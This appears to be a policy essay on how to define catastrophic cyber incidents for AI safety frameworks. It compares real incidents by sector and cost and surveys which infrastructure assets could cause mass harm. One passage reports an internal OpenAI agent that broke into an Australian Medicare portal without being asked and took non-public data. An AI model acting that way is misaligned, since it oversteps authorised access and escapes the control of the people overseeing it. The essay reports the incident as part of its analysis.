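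| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Energy; transportation | None known | No agreed total; ransom of $4.4 million | 5 days | Drivers in the south-eastern US |
| JBS, May 2021 | Food and agriculture | None known | No agreed total; ransom of $11 million | About 4 days | Meat plants in the US, Canada and Australia |
| MGM Resorts, September 2023 | Commercial facilities | None known | About $100 million | About 10 days | Guests at hotels and casinos across the US |
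| Aliquippa water authority, November 2023 | Water and wastewater | None | No published total | No interruption to supply | No customers lost water |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Healthcare | None confirmed | About $3.1 billion to its owner | Weeks to months | Data on more than 190 million people; hospitals and pharmacies across the US |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Healthcare | One, with several contributing causes | About £33 million | Several months | More than 10,000 appointments and 1,700 procedures postponed |
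| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Critical manufacturing | None known | £1.9 billion | Production stopped for about 5 weeks | More than 5,000 organisations |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Energy | None | No published total | No interruption to supply | Nobody lost heat or power |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Government services | None | No published total | Brief; OpenAI reported it 12 weeks later | No sign of access to patient records |
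| *CrowdStrike outage, July 2024* | Several, starting with information technology | None confirmed | About $5.4 billion to large US companies | Days | 8.5 million computers |
| *Grounding of US flights, November 2026* | Transportation | None | Perhaps over $500 million to airlines | 4 to 5 hours, then days of delays | More than 18,000 flights cancelled |

The costs are only roughly comparable. The figure for Change Healthcare is what its owner, UnitedHealth, lost in 2024, and excludes losses at the hospitals and pharmacies that depended on Change Healthcare. The figures for NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover are estimates of the damage to all the victims. The deaths column is probably incomplete, because it is hard to link a death to a delayed test or a diverted ambulance.

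### One sector, very different harm

Change Healthcare and Synnovis are both in the healthcare sector. Change Healthcare handles prescriptions and insurance claims for a large part of the American health system. After a ransomware gang disabled it, pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and doctors could not bill for their work for weeks. UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion to keep them operating.

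Synnovis runs blood tests for several large hospitals in south-east London. When ransomware disabled its systems, the hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which most patients can safely receive, and the health service appealed for donors. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. This is the only death in the table, although the attack cost a small fraction of what the Change Healthcare attack did.

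Both attacks did so much harm because many hospitals relied on a single supplier, whereas hardly anyone else depends on a dental practice's computers.

Attacks on the energy sector vary similarly in severity. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American east coast. When attackers reached its office computers, the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel.

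The attack in Poland on 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly 500,000 people. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted communications but did not interrupt electricity or heat. The following August, Poland's cyber incident response team, CERT Polska (2026), disclosed that a second heat and power plant had also been a target that month. It had earlier attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service.

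The Polish attacks and the attack on Colonial Pipeline all fall under "energy", but the Polish attacks did much less harm. They may still have been worse if judged by what might have happened had half a million people lost their heating in midwinter.

### Casinos, cattle and a water pump

How essential a sector sounds is also an unreliable sign of how much damage an attack on it will do. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran disabled a controller at a station that maintains water pressure in two townships. Staff ran the station by hand, and the water kept flowing. An attack on the casino company MGM Resorts did far more damage, although most people would say that water matters more than casinos. Guests had trouble with room keys, slot machines and bookings for about ten days, and the company put the cost at about $100 million.

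The attack on JBS, the world's largest meat company, falls between these cases in severity. JBS stopped work at its American beef plants, which handle about a fifth of the country's cattle, raising fears of shortages. The plants were running again within days, and JBS said it had lost less than a day's production. A month-long outage would have done much more harm, though the sector would have been the same.

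The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which provided statistics on the country's public health insurance scheme, was serious for a different reason. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke in while researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. The article uses documents tabled in parliament to date the breach to 19 June, although the prime minister had first given the date as 18 July.

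Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it (AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)). He was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and OpenAI did not report it until 10 September. Officials had good reason to be alarmed, as they did after the attack on Sony Pictures, but in both cases the reason had little to do with the victim's sector.

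The choice of list also affects whether this breach counts. The agency that ran the portal would belong to government services on the American list, but Australia's list has no sector for government. An Australian rule based on that list might not cover the breach, unless a regulator decided that Medicare statistics were part of healthcare.

### The costliest cases

NotPetya was malware that destroyed data on the computers it reached. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and companies first, then spread to multinationals, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European delivery business owned by FedEx. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and Merck borrowed doses of one of its own vaccines from an American stockpile. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

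NotPetya is hard to label by sector because it had so many victims. This makes no difference under the American list, since nearly all of them belonged to a listed sector. But NotPetya shows that an attack can cause very large losses by spreading across many industries, as well as by hitting one vital facility.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover followed a third pattern, stopping the company's own factories and spreading losses to its suppliers and dealers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's central estimate of £1.9 billion is about $2.55 billion, according to Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025). Wells (2025) gives the centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and even the low end is well above $1 billion. Yet the centre rated the attack only Category 3 on its five-point scale, which leaves two categories for more severe events.

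A faulty update can do as much damage as most of these attacks. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Of the ten incidents in the table, only NotPetya has a higher estimate.

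The grounding of US flights on 13 November 2026 was much shorter. It lasted more than four hours according to ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026), and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Officials said new technology had overloaded old equipment in the air traffic control system, causing gaps in communications and radar. The homeland security secretary said nobody had been in danger and that more than 3,000 flights had landed safely.

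Airlines needed the weekend to recover. Vasile (2026), in *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimated the cost to the four largest airlines at $345 million, and says the total for all carriers could exceed half a billion dollars. The exact cause is still disputed. The transportation secretary blamed a router that a contractor had installed, but the router maker's parent company said the device had worked as intended.

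The stoppage showed how much of the country one system can bring to a halt, but the harm was mostly cancelled trips and lost revenue. If an attacker had caused it, many people would probably have called it a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure. A tier meant for the worst outcomes should probably exclude it whatever the cause.

### Where the label and a threshold disagree

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's newer framework set the bar for catastrophe at roughly 50 casualties or $1 billion. Applied to the table, with "casualties" meaning people killed or seriously injured and any economic loss counting towards the billion, that threshold divides the ten incidents quite differently from the sector label:

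- **Both include:** NotPetya, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover.
- **Only the sector label includes:** Colonial Pipeline, JBS, MGM Resorts, Aliquippa, Synnovis, the Polish energy sites and the Medicare portal.
- **Only the threshold includes:** none on the American list, but Jaguar Land Rover on the British one.

All three incidents in the first group qualify because of the financial losses they caused. The CrowdStrike outage would also qualify if the threshold covered accidents. The grounding of flights would probably fall short, but it is close enough that the result could depend on how losses are counted. If half a million travellers had each lost $1,000 in hotel bills, missed events and wasted time, the total would be about $1 billion.

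Counting every kind of economic loss is a broader test than the one in SB 53, which refers to property damage. Most of the Jaguar Land Rover loss came from lost production at the company and its suppliers, and most of UnitedHealth's came from lost business and the cost of responding. On a strict reading of "property damage", neither attack is likely to have caused a billion dollars' worth. NotPetya is more likely to qualify because it wrecked a great many computers, but much of its cost also came from interrupted business.

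The threshold seems clearly right to exclude four of the seven incidents that only the label includes: the attacks on MGM, JBS and Aliquippa, and the Medicare breach. All four did limited harm, and a developer that treated them as catastrophes would have no stronger response left for an incident a hundred times worse.

Someone could reasonably want a serious tier to include the other three attacks. A patient died after the attack on Synnovis, and the disruption lasted for months. The shutdown of Colonial Pipeline led to an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington, D.C. In Poland, the attackers were apparently trying to sabotage energy supplies in winter. But the label includes these attacks only because it includes everything, so their inclusion is weak evidence that it identifies severe attacks.

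The threshold also has an odd result, because it puts the Jaguar Land Rover attack, which mainly cost people money, in the top tier and leaves out the Synnovis attack, which contributed to a death. A drafter who cares more about lives could lower the casualty figure, but the top tier would then include more hospital attacks. That choice would at least be explicit in the text, where others can dispute it.

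In this small sample, membership of a listed sector does not distinguish severe incidents from the rest. All three incidents above the threshold hit a listed sector, and so did all seven below it. But the sample consists of well-known incidents rather than a random selection, and small attacks on law firms and advertising agencies, which generally belong to no listed sector, rarely make the news. Among all cyberattacks, the label must exclude some, so it might help a little in identifying severe ones.

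### How much information a label can carry

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how much a feature should change the estimated odds that an attack is severe. It is the share of severe attacks that have the feature, divided by the share of other attacks that have it. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose that one attack in 10,000 is catastrophic and that 80 per cent of all attacks, including every catastrophic one, hit a listed sector. Knowing only that an attack hit a listed sector then raises the chance that it is catastrophic by a factor of 1.25 (100 divided by 80), from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

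Suppose that a much narrower class of assets, such as the control rooms of the largest power grids, receives 0.1 per cent of all attacks but 50 per cent of the catastrophic ones. An attack on one of these assets is then 500 times (50 divided by 0.1) as likely to be catastrophic as the average attack. Its chance of being catastrophic is about 5 per cent.

It may be easier to see with a million imaginary attacks:

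| Invented example | Attacks | Catastrophic attacks | Chance that an attack is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Listed sectors | 800,000 | 100 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Narrow asset class | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 20 |

Strictly, the ratio should compare catastrophic attacks with the others, not with all attacks. When catastrophes are this rare, the difference is small.

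The narrow class has two drawbacks. It misses half of the catastrophic attacks, so a definition would need another way to include them. Also, 19 out of 20 attacks on these assets would not be catastrophic, though that rate of false alarms seems tolerable when the alternative is a disaster. The sector label would produce 7,999 false alarms for each catastrophe.

The percentages are made up, but the share of all attacks that a label covers always limits its ratio. A label that covers 80 per cent of all attacks can't have a ratio much above 1.25, because it can't cover more than 100 per cent of the catastrophic ones. A label with a ratio of 500 can cover at most about 0.2 per cent of attacks. A drafter can therefore work out a label's highest possible ratio from ordinary incident records, without knowing anything about catastrophes.

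The FBI received 2,385 ransomware complaints in 2022, and 870 of them, or about 36 per cent, came from organisations in the sixteen sectors. If those proportions held for all attacks, the ratio could be at most about 2.7, which would raise a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is severe to roughly 1 in 3,600. The true ceiling is probably lower, because CISA thinks the overwhelming majority of organisations belong to a sector, and the FBI's count may therefore omit many victims that CISA would include.

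Membership of a particular sector may be better evidence of severity than membership of the list as a whole. The FBI recorded no ransomware complaints from the nuclear sector that year, so an attack there would be unusual and might deserve special attention. But the nuclear sector is informative because it is small and its members have much in common, like the narrow asset class in the example. This reasoning doesn't extend to commercial facilities, a large and varied sector that includes millions of shops and apartment buildings.

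The lists are also of limited use for ruling attacks out. In the invented example, a developer could safely ignore the 200,000 attacks outside the listed sectors, but only because the example assumes that every catastrophic attack hits a listed sector. That assumption was deliberately generous to the label, and the British list would have ruled out the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Even if the assumption holds, removing a fifth of the attacks leaves a tier far too large to reserve for the worst.

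Safety frameworks usually classify models rather than attacks, which makes sector membership even weaker evidence of severity. The same hacking skills work in nearly any sector, so almost every model that has them could help someone attack at least one listed organisation.

### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

Membership of a listed sector might be a useful sign of severity if officials knew how likely a serious AI-related failure was in each sector and how bad it would be. A developer could then give more weight to some sectors than to others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for roughly this information, but the agencies' first assessments did not provide it.

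GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows where they fell short. Nine agencies had submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector, and GAO checked each for six basic steps:

| Step | What GAO found in the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 did so fully, 2 partly |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | All 17 did so fully |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
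| Evaluate the level of risk | None did so fully |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 did so fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

Most of the assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible impacts, but only one gave the likelihood of a threat succeeding. Without a level of risk, which combines likelihood with the magnitude of harm, agencies could not tell which risks deserved more attention. GAO thought this partly explained why so few had matched their safety measures to particular risks.

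GAO attributed the shortcomings in the agencies' risk assessments to the 90-day deadline, the lack of data about a fast-changing technology, and guidance from the Department of Homeland Security that had not asked for likelihoods. Agencies might have done better with more time and clearer instructions. The size of the sectors may also be part of the problem, though GAO did not cite it. "Healthcare" includes both Change Healthcare and a village dentist, and a single probability for the two would mean very little.

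They have had more time but still lack complete guidance. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but it didn't fully address likelihood, and the department promised to fill the gaps by 31 March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. The department attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out NSM-22, the memorandum that lists the sixteen sectors, while the Trump administration reviewed federal infrastructure policy.

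For now, a developer can't look up an official ranking of AI risks by sector, though the assessments may help an agency decide how to advise the companies it works with. GAO didn't name the sectors in its findings because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so outsiders can't tell which agency came closest to estimating a likelihood.

### Rare disasters and a short record

This argument relies heavily on past incidents, and a good objection is that the worst disasters are rare. A list of critical sectors might indicate what an attack could do, in which case it is unsurprising that most attacks on those sectors are fairly mild. Similarly, most small earthquakes near a nuclear plant do no damage, but the plant's location still matters when assessing the risk.

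The objection is right that ten incidents can prove little. Even if one attack in five were catastrophic, a sample of ten would have about an 11 per cent chance of including no catastrophic attacks. If the true rate were one in 10,000, as in the invented example, we would need about 30,000 incidents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. At the rate CISA expected, its reporting rule would take nearly two years to bring in that many substantial incidents.

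Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Many of the attackers in the table were criminals who wanted a ransom, which gave them some reason to avoid mass deaths. Governments with the skill to do worse have mostly held back, perhaps because they feared retaliation. If AI models give the same skill to people who want to cause as much harm as possible, future attacks could be more severe. Safety frameworks exist largely because of this possibility, so it would be a mistake for them to base their tiers only on past losses.

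A threshold that counts only the harm that has occurred ranks the Polish attack below the one on MGM. Even if an investigator learned that the heat and power plant had come within minutes of shutting down, the ranking would not change. This is a weakness of such thresholds. A definition could instead use the amount of harm an attack was reasonably capable of causing, although someone would then have to estimate it.

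The objection gives much less support to the sector label. It would give more if the potential for disaster were spread fairly evenly across the listed sectors and mostly absent elsewhere. But a year-long outage at every MGM casino would ruin the company and put many people out of work without coming near a mass-casualty event. A longer record of attacks on the casino sector would probably still contain no disaster on that scale.

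The potential for disaster also varies widely within a sector, and even within a single attack. When one of the Polish wind farms goes offline, other generators can usually make up for it, much as they do when the wind drops. A district heating network has fewer alternatives, because heat doesn't travel far and most homes connected to it have no boiler of their own. To judge how close Poland came to a disaster, officials would need to know how long the buildings would have stayed warm, how quickly engineers could have restarted the plant by hand, and whether the second plant served the same city.

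## Which assets could cause a catastrophe if they failed?

Few kinds of asset could kill thousands of people by failing. The clearest examples are large dams above towns, chemical plants near cities, and power grids that stay down for days in extreme weather. A long grid failure could also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the loss of a major payment system might too. In most sectors, only a small minority of assets could cause losses on either scale.

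Many assets could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage if they failed, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. Far fewer could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

Almost all the deaths measured so far came from storms, floods, accidents and technical faults. These deaths show how much harm losing an asset can do, but not whether a hacker could cause that loss. The estimates for catastrophic cyberattacks come from models, and nobody has been able to check the largest estimates against a real event.

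### Power grids

A blackout mostly kills people indirectly. Heating stops, people burn fuel indoors, traffic lights go out, and medical devices at home run out of battery. The death toll therefore depends at least as much on the weather and the length of the outage as on how many people lose power.

The table compares two real blackouts with the scenario in Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market wrote with the University of Cambridge.

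| Event | Basis | People without power | Length | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | Measured | More than 4.5 million | Up to 4 days | 246 (official count for the storm) | $80–130 billion |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Measured | More than 50 million | About 10 hours, longer in places | 8 reported; possibly 150 or more | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Lloyd's scenario, north-eastern US | Modelled | 93 million | About 4 days | A rise in mortality | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |

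In February 2021, extreme cold froze gas wells and power stations across Texas and its neighbours. For more than two days, the Texas grid had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of action, nearly half its record winter demand. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards, describes how operators cut off customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Some people had no power for four days.

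Texas health officials counted 246 deaths, close to two-thirds of them from hypothermia (Svitek, 2022, Texas Tribune). The true number may be much higher. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed News estimated that the actual toll was four or five times that, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths. But the official count covers the whole storm, including traffic accidents, so the blackout did not cause all of these deaths. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* isolates the effect of outages a little better. Of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 lost power or water, and mortality was slightly higher in those homes.

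The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected about ten times as many people but apparently killed fewer. The weather was mild and most people had power again within a day, with waits of up to 16 hours reported in heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares actual deaths with the number expected without a blackout. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, more than half of them among women aged 85 or over, and finds no clear increase in Portugal.

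It is uncertain how many of those deaths the blackout caused. Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate ranges from 28 to 300, and the increase is no longer apparent over a full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and got a similar estimate of 147. That estimate was not statistically significant, and they noted that comparable increases had occurred in earlier years without a blackout.

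Even 167 deaths would be only three or four for every million people in Spain. The rate in Texas was several times higher.

Restoring power quickly probably prevented many deaths in Spain. Engineers could do this because most of the equipment still worked. The operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, according to *Blackout in Spain*. Texas came close to a much worse failure. At one point, operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 megawatts of generators from disconnecting automatically. Losing them could have blacked out the entire Texas grid, and restarting it from nothing might have taken weeks. An attack that destroyed large transformers could be worse still, because manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver a replacement.

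Very few individual power stations or substations could cause a catastrophe if they failed alone. Engineers design large grids to survive the sudden loss of any single major component, so a wide blackout usually requires several failures at once or a failure of the systems that coordinate the grid. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that local developments had affected the whole system in the Iberian blackout. Fortune (2015) reported that in the Lloyd's scenario, hackers disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States, and twice as many in the version that costs $1 trillion.

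Lloyd's earns money from insuring risks like this one, so some scepticism about its figures is reasonable. Spain's main business federation put the cost of the 2025 blackout there at about €1.6 billion. Even the lower Lloyd's figure is several times that per person per day. But a four-day outage exhausts fuel for back-up generators, spoils stocks and stops factories in ways that a ten-hour outage doesn't. Losses per person in Texas were also far higher than in the Lloyd's scenario, partly because of burst pipes and frozen refineries. The $243 billion estimate therefore seems plausible, but no real precedent supports the trillion-dollar one.

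### Dams

American regulators already classify dams by the harm their failure would cause. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that nearly 17,000 of more than 92,000 dams, or 18 per cent, are "high-hazard potential". A dam gets this rating if its failure would probably kill at least one person, according to *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (Normand, 2023). The rating doesn't depend on how likely the dam is to fail.

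This is a much better filter than membership in the dams sector because it removes about four in five dams. It is still too broad for a top tier, since a dam above a single farmhouse can have the same rating as a dam above a city.

The worst dam failures have killed more people than any other event in this section. In 1975, extreme rainfall destroyed the Banqiao dam in China and many others nearby. Geotechnical News (2018) gives a death toll of 171,000. The Chemical Engineer's *The Forgotten and the Dammed* estimates that at least 26,000 people drowned on the first night and that between 240,000 and a million died in total. Much of the disagreement is about how many later deaths from hunger and disease to include. In 2023, two dams collapsed above the Libyan city of Derna. *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)* reports 4,000 confirmed deaths and a likely total closer to 12,000.

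American dam failures have been far less deadly. Normand cites reports of about 3,500 casualties in more than 1,600 failures since the mid-1800s, although these numbers are hard to confirm. Many of the failures involved small dams or spillways, the channels that release excess water.

Warning time often determines how many people die. When two dams failed in Michigan in May 2020, about 10,000 people left their homes and nobody was reported hurt. ASCE's *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025) attributes this partly to an earlier emergency exercise. About 82 per cent of state-regulated high-hazard dams had an emergency plan in 2024. A Nebraska dam that failed in 2019, killing one person, had no formal plan because it was not classed as high-hazard.

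A dam can also cause a large loss without failing. In 2017, damage to the spillways of a large dam in California led officials to evacuate nearly 200,000 people. The emergency response and repairs cost about $1.1 billion, although the dam held.

It is much less clear that a cyberattack could cause a disaster like Banqiao or Derna. Floods, poor construction, erosion and lack of maintenance cause many dam failures, and a hacker can't produce any of them directly. But Normand also lists misoperation as a cause, and notes that an attacker might alter how a dam operates. In 2013, an intruder gained access to the controls of a small dam in New York state, but staff had disconnected its gate for maintenance. A count of high-hazard dams is therefore an upper limit on the number of dams where a cyberattack could kill someone, and the true number is probably much lower.

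### Chemical plants

A toxic gas can kill people several kilometres from a plant before they have time to leave. In the worst industrial accident of this kind, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 tons of methyl isocyanate in 1984. More than 2,000 people died at the time and thousands more died later, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Several federal programmes have counted American chemical sites, each using a different test:

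| Group of American sites | Number |
|---|---|
| Produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals (2023) | About 45,000 |
| Had filed a risk management plan (end of 2019) | About 12,000 |
| Rated high-risk by a security programme that ended in 2023 | 3,200 |
| Had more than 1 million people in the worst-case zone (early 2000s) | 123 |

The largest figure is a Department of Homeland Security estimate cited in GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). The number of risk management plans comes from EPA (2020). Companies must file these plans if they hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous substances. Chemistry World reported the security programme's count, taken from more than 40,000 sites that the programme had screened. The last figure is from a 2003 GAO report, which also found about 600 sites with between 100,000 and a million people in the zone.

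The groups overlap but are not nested. Still, they suggest that around one site in a few hundred could endanger a million people. A later analysis, Congressional Research Service (2020), used the same approach, sorting plans by whether the worst-case zone held at least 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million people.

If a million people are in the zone, a release would expose only some of them, because the zone is a circle around the site and the wind would carry a cloud in only one direction. EPA's worst case for a toxic gas also assumes that the largest container empties within ten minutes and that active safety systems, such as automatic shut-off valves, don't work. In most real accidents, some of those systems work, and people can reduce their exposure by staying indoors with the windows shut.

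The department also estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals. That number is useful for planning, but it is a poor estimate of casualties. GAO compares the worst possible result of terrorists obtaining the chemicals to a nuclear explosion. That comparison also covers theft and use as a weapon, so it doesn't describe what a cyberattack on a plant's controls would do.

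The counts are out of date. The security programme lapsed in July 2023, and CISA has warned that it no longer has current information on where companies keep the chemicals of concern.

### Nuclear power plants

The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, at around 55 sites. Nearly all of them could cause a very costly disaster if their safety systems failed completely, whereas many dams and chemical plants could not. If a reactor loses cooling, its fuel can melt, and radioactive material can then escape if the containment building also fails.

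Experts disagree widely about how many people a major nuclear accident would kill. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 people within months. A group of United Nations agencies later predicted up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people with the highest exposure, while some independent estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. The difference depends largely on whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer in proportion to their size, which is hard to detect in health records.

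The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident caused no known deaths from acute radiation sickness. But more than 2,000 people died from the effects of evacuation and displacement, many of them elderly patients whom officials had moved in a hurry. The Japanese government put the cost at more than ¥20 trillion, or close to $200 billion.

American models of nuclear accidents now predict fewer early deaths than they once did. A 1982 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included worst cases with tens of thousands of early deaths. A 2012 study by the Commission found essentially no risk of early deaths in the accidents it modelled, because they would develop slowly enough for people to leave and would release less radioactive material than the 1982 study had assumed. Critics say an evacuation might go less smoothly than the 2012 model assumed.

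American nuclear plants keep their most important safety systems separate from outside networks, and many of those systems use older electronics that an intruder can't reprogram remotely. A cyberattack therefore seems unlikely to cause a meltdown, but the cost of one could approach OpenAI's threshold even if very few people died.

### Water systems

An attack on a water system could contaminate the water and make people ill, or cut off the supply to homes, hospitals and fire crews. Most systems are too small for the failure of one to cause a catastrophe. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and around 1 per cent of them, each serving more than 100,000 people, supply close to half the population.

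The most serious modern American case was an accident in Milwaukee in 1993, when a parasite passed through a water treatment plant and made about 400,000 people ill. More than 50 died, most of them with immune systems weakened by AIDS. An attack with the same result would exceed California's threshold.

Officials can usually limit the harm by telling people to boil their water. During the Texas freeze, more than 14 million people were told to do so because pipes had burst or pumps had lost power. This was extremely disruptive, but the official count does not list contaminated water among the main causes of death. Storage tanks, tankers and manual operation can also maintain supply for a few days.

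These measures depend on someone noticing the problem, and they become harder to use as more systems fail together, because neighbouring towns can't lend each other tankers or engineers. In 2024, EPA's inspector general checked 1,062 systems serving 193 million people and found critical or high-risk security weaknesses in 97 of them, which served about 27 million. The inspectors looked only from outside, so the result doesn't show how many of those weaknesses would let an attacker interfere with treatment. The report also cited a model in which a nationwide loss of water service would put $43.5 billion of economic activity at risk per day.

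### Hospitals

Hospitals are the only class here with statistical estimates of deaths from cyberattacks. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died there, compared with about three in 100 normally. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in total.

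The true toll was presumably higher, because the study covers only some patients and doesn't count people who died elsewhere after an ambulance had to take them further. But the estimate is based on a fairly small number of deaths, and attacked hospitals may differ from others in ways the records don't show.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals also affect nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that had lost their computer systems. The two departments received more ambulances, patients waited longer, and confirmed stroke cases more than doubled.

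Attributing a particular death to an attack is much harder. In 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had gone to a more distant hospital because of ransomware. They concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The statistical studies avoid this problem by comparing groups, but they can't identify which patients would have survived without an attack.

An attack on one of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States is unlikely to kill 50 people, but an attack on all the hospitals in a region could. If a region had 10,000 patients in hospital and the extra risk were the same as in the Medicare study, about 100 more of them would die. This estimate is rough, because younger patients are less vulnerable, but the risk might be higher if no nearby hospital could take emergencies. The most dangerous single targets are therefore probably suppliers that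 many hospitals rely on, such as the London blood-testing company Synnovis.

### Payment systems and large banks

A payment failure can spread between banks because they use the money they receive each day to make their own payments. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) models this using data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments.

In the model, hackers prevent one large bank from sending payments for a day, but it can still receive them. Money builds up there, and other banks end the day with much less than usual. An attack on any of the five most active banks affects 38 per cent of the network on average.

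Other banks' reaction could do more damage than the attack. If they notice the problem and hold back payments to protect themselves, the value of missed payments can exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. Most of those payments could go through later, so this isn't the same as losing two and a half days of output. But a company that is paid late may miss a loan repayment or fail to pay its staff.

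Five banks out of more than 4,000 could cause this disruption alone. The economists also found that several smaller banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair a significant part of the system if they failed together. They might fail together if they all used the same technology supplier.

Other estimates are much larger. In a 2023 scenario, Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The estimate ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. This wide range suggests that the effects of a long outage are poorly understood.

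The measured evidence covers only short failures. In February 2021, an operational error stopped Fedwire and other Federal Reserve services for several hours, with little lasting damage. Central banks can extend the working day, lend to banks that are short of cash, and let institutions settle later. These measures work less well if an attacker has corrupted the records of who owes what, because everyone must then agree on the correct figures before payments can resume.

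### Cloud services and shared software

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide around 60 per cent of the world's rented cloud computing. A failure at one of them can stop thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses from operating. Widely used software creates the same risk even without a central facility. For example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024.

So far, real failures have been short or fairly easy to repair. Engineers fixed many of the CrowdStrike crashes by restarting each machine and deleting one file. An attack that wiped the same machines would have cost far more, because their owners would have had to rebuild them from backups.

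In 2018, Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR estimated that a three-to-six-day outage at a leading cloud provider would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion. Companies have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then, so the figure is probably too low now. It is still far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition, partly because many businesses can postpone sales and office work for a few days.

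Cloud providers run separate groups of data centres so that a fire or software fault in one region doesn't usually affect the others. Some customers also keep a copy of their systems with a second provider. Experts disagree about how much these measures help, since running a service on two clouds is expensive and a mistake in a shared component, such as the system that checks passwords, can still affect every region.

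### Telephone networks and satellite timing

A telephone network failure can prevent people from calling an ambulance. In February 2024, an error during a network change disconnected AT&T's mobile customers across the United States for at least 12 hours. The Federal Communications Commission found that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. The number of people harmed as a result is unknown, and many callers probably found another phone.

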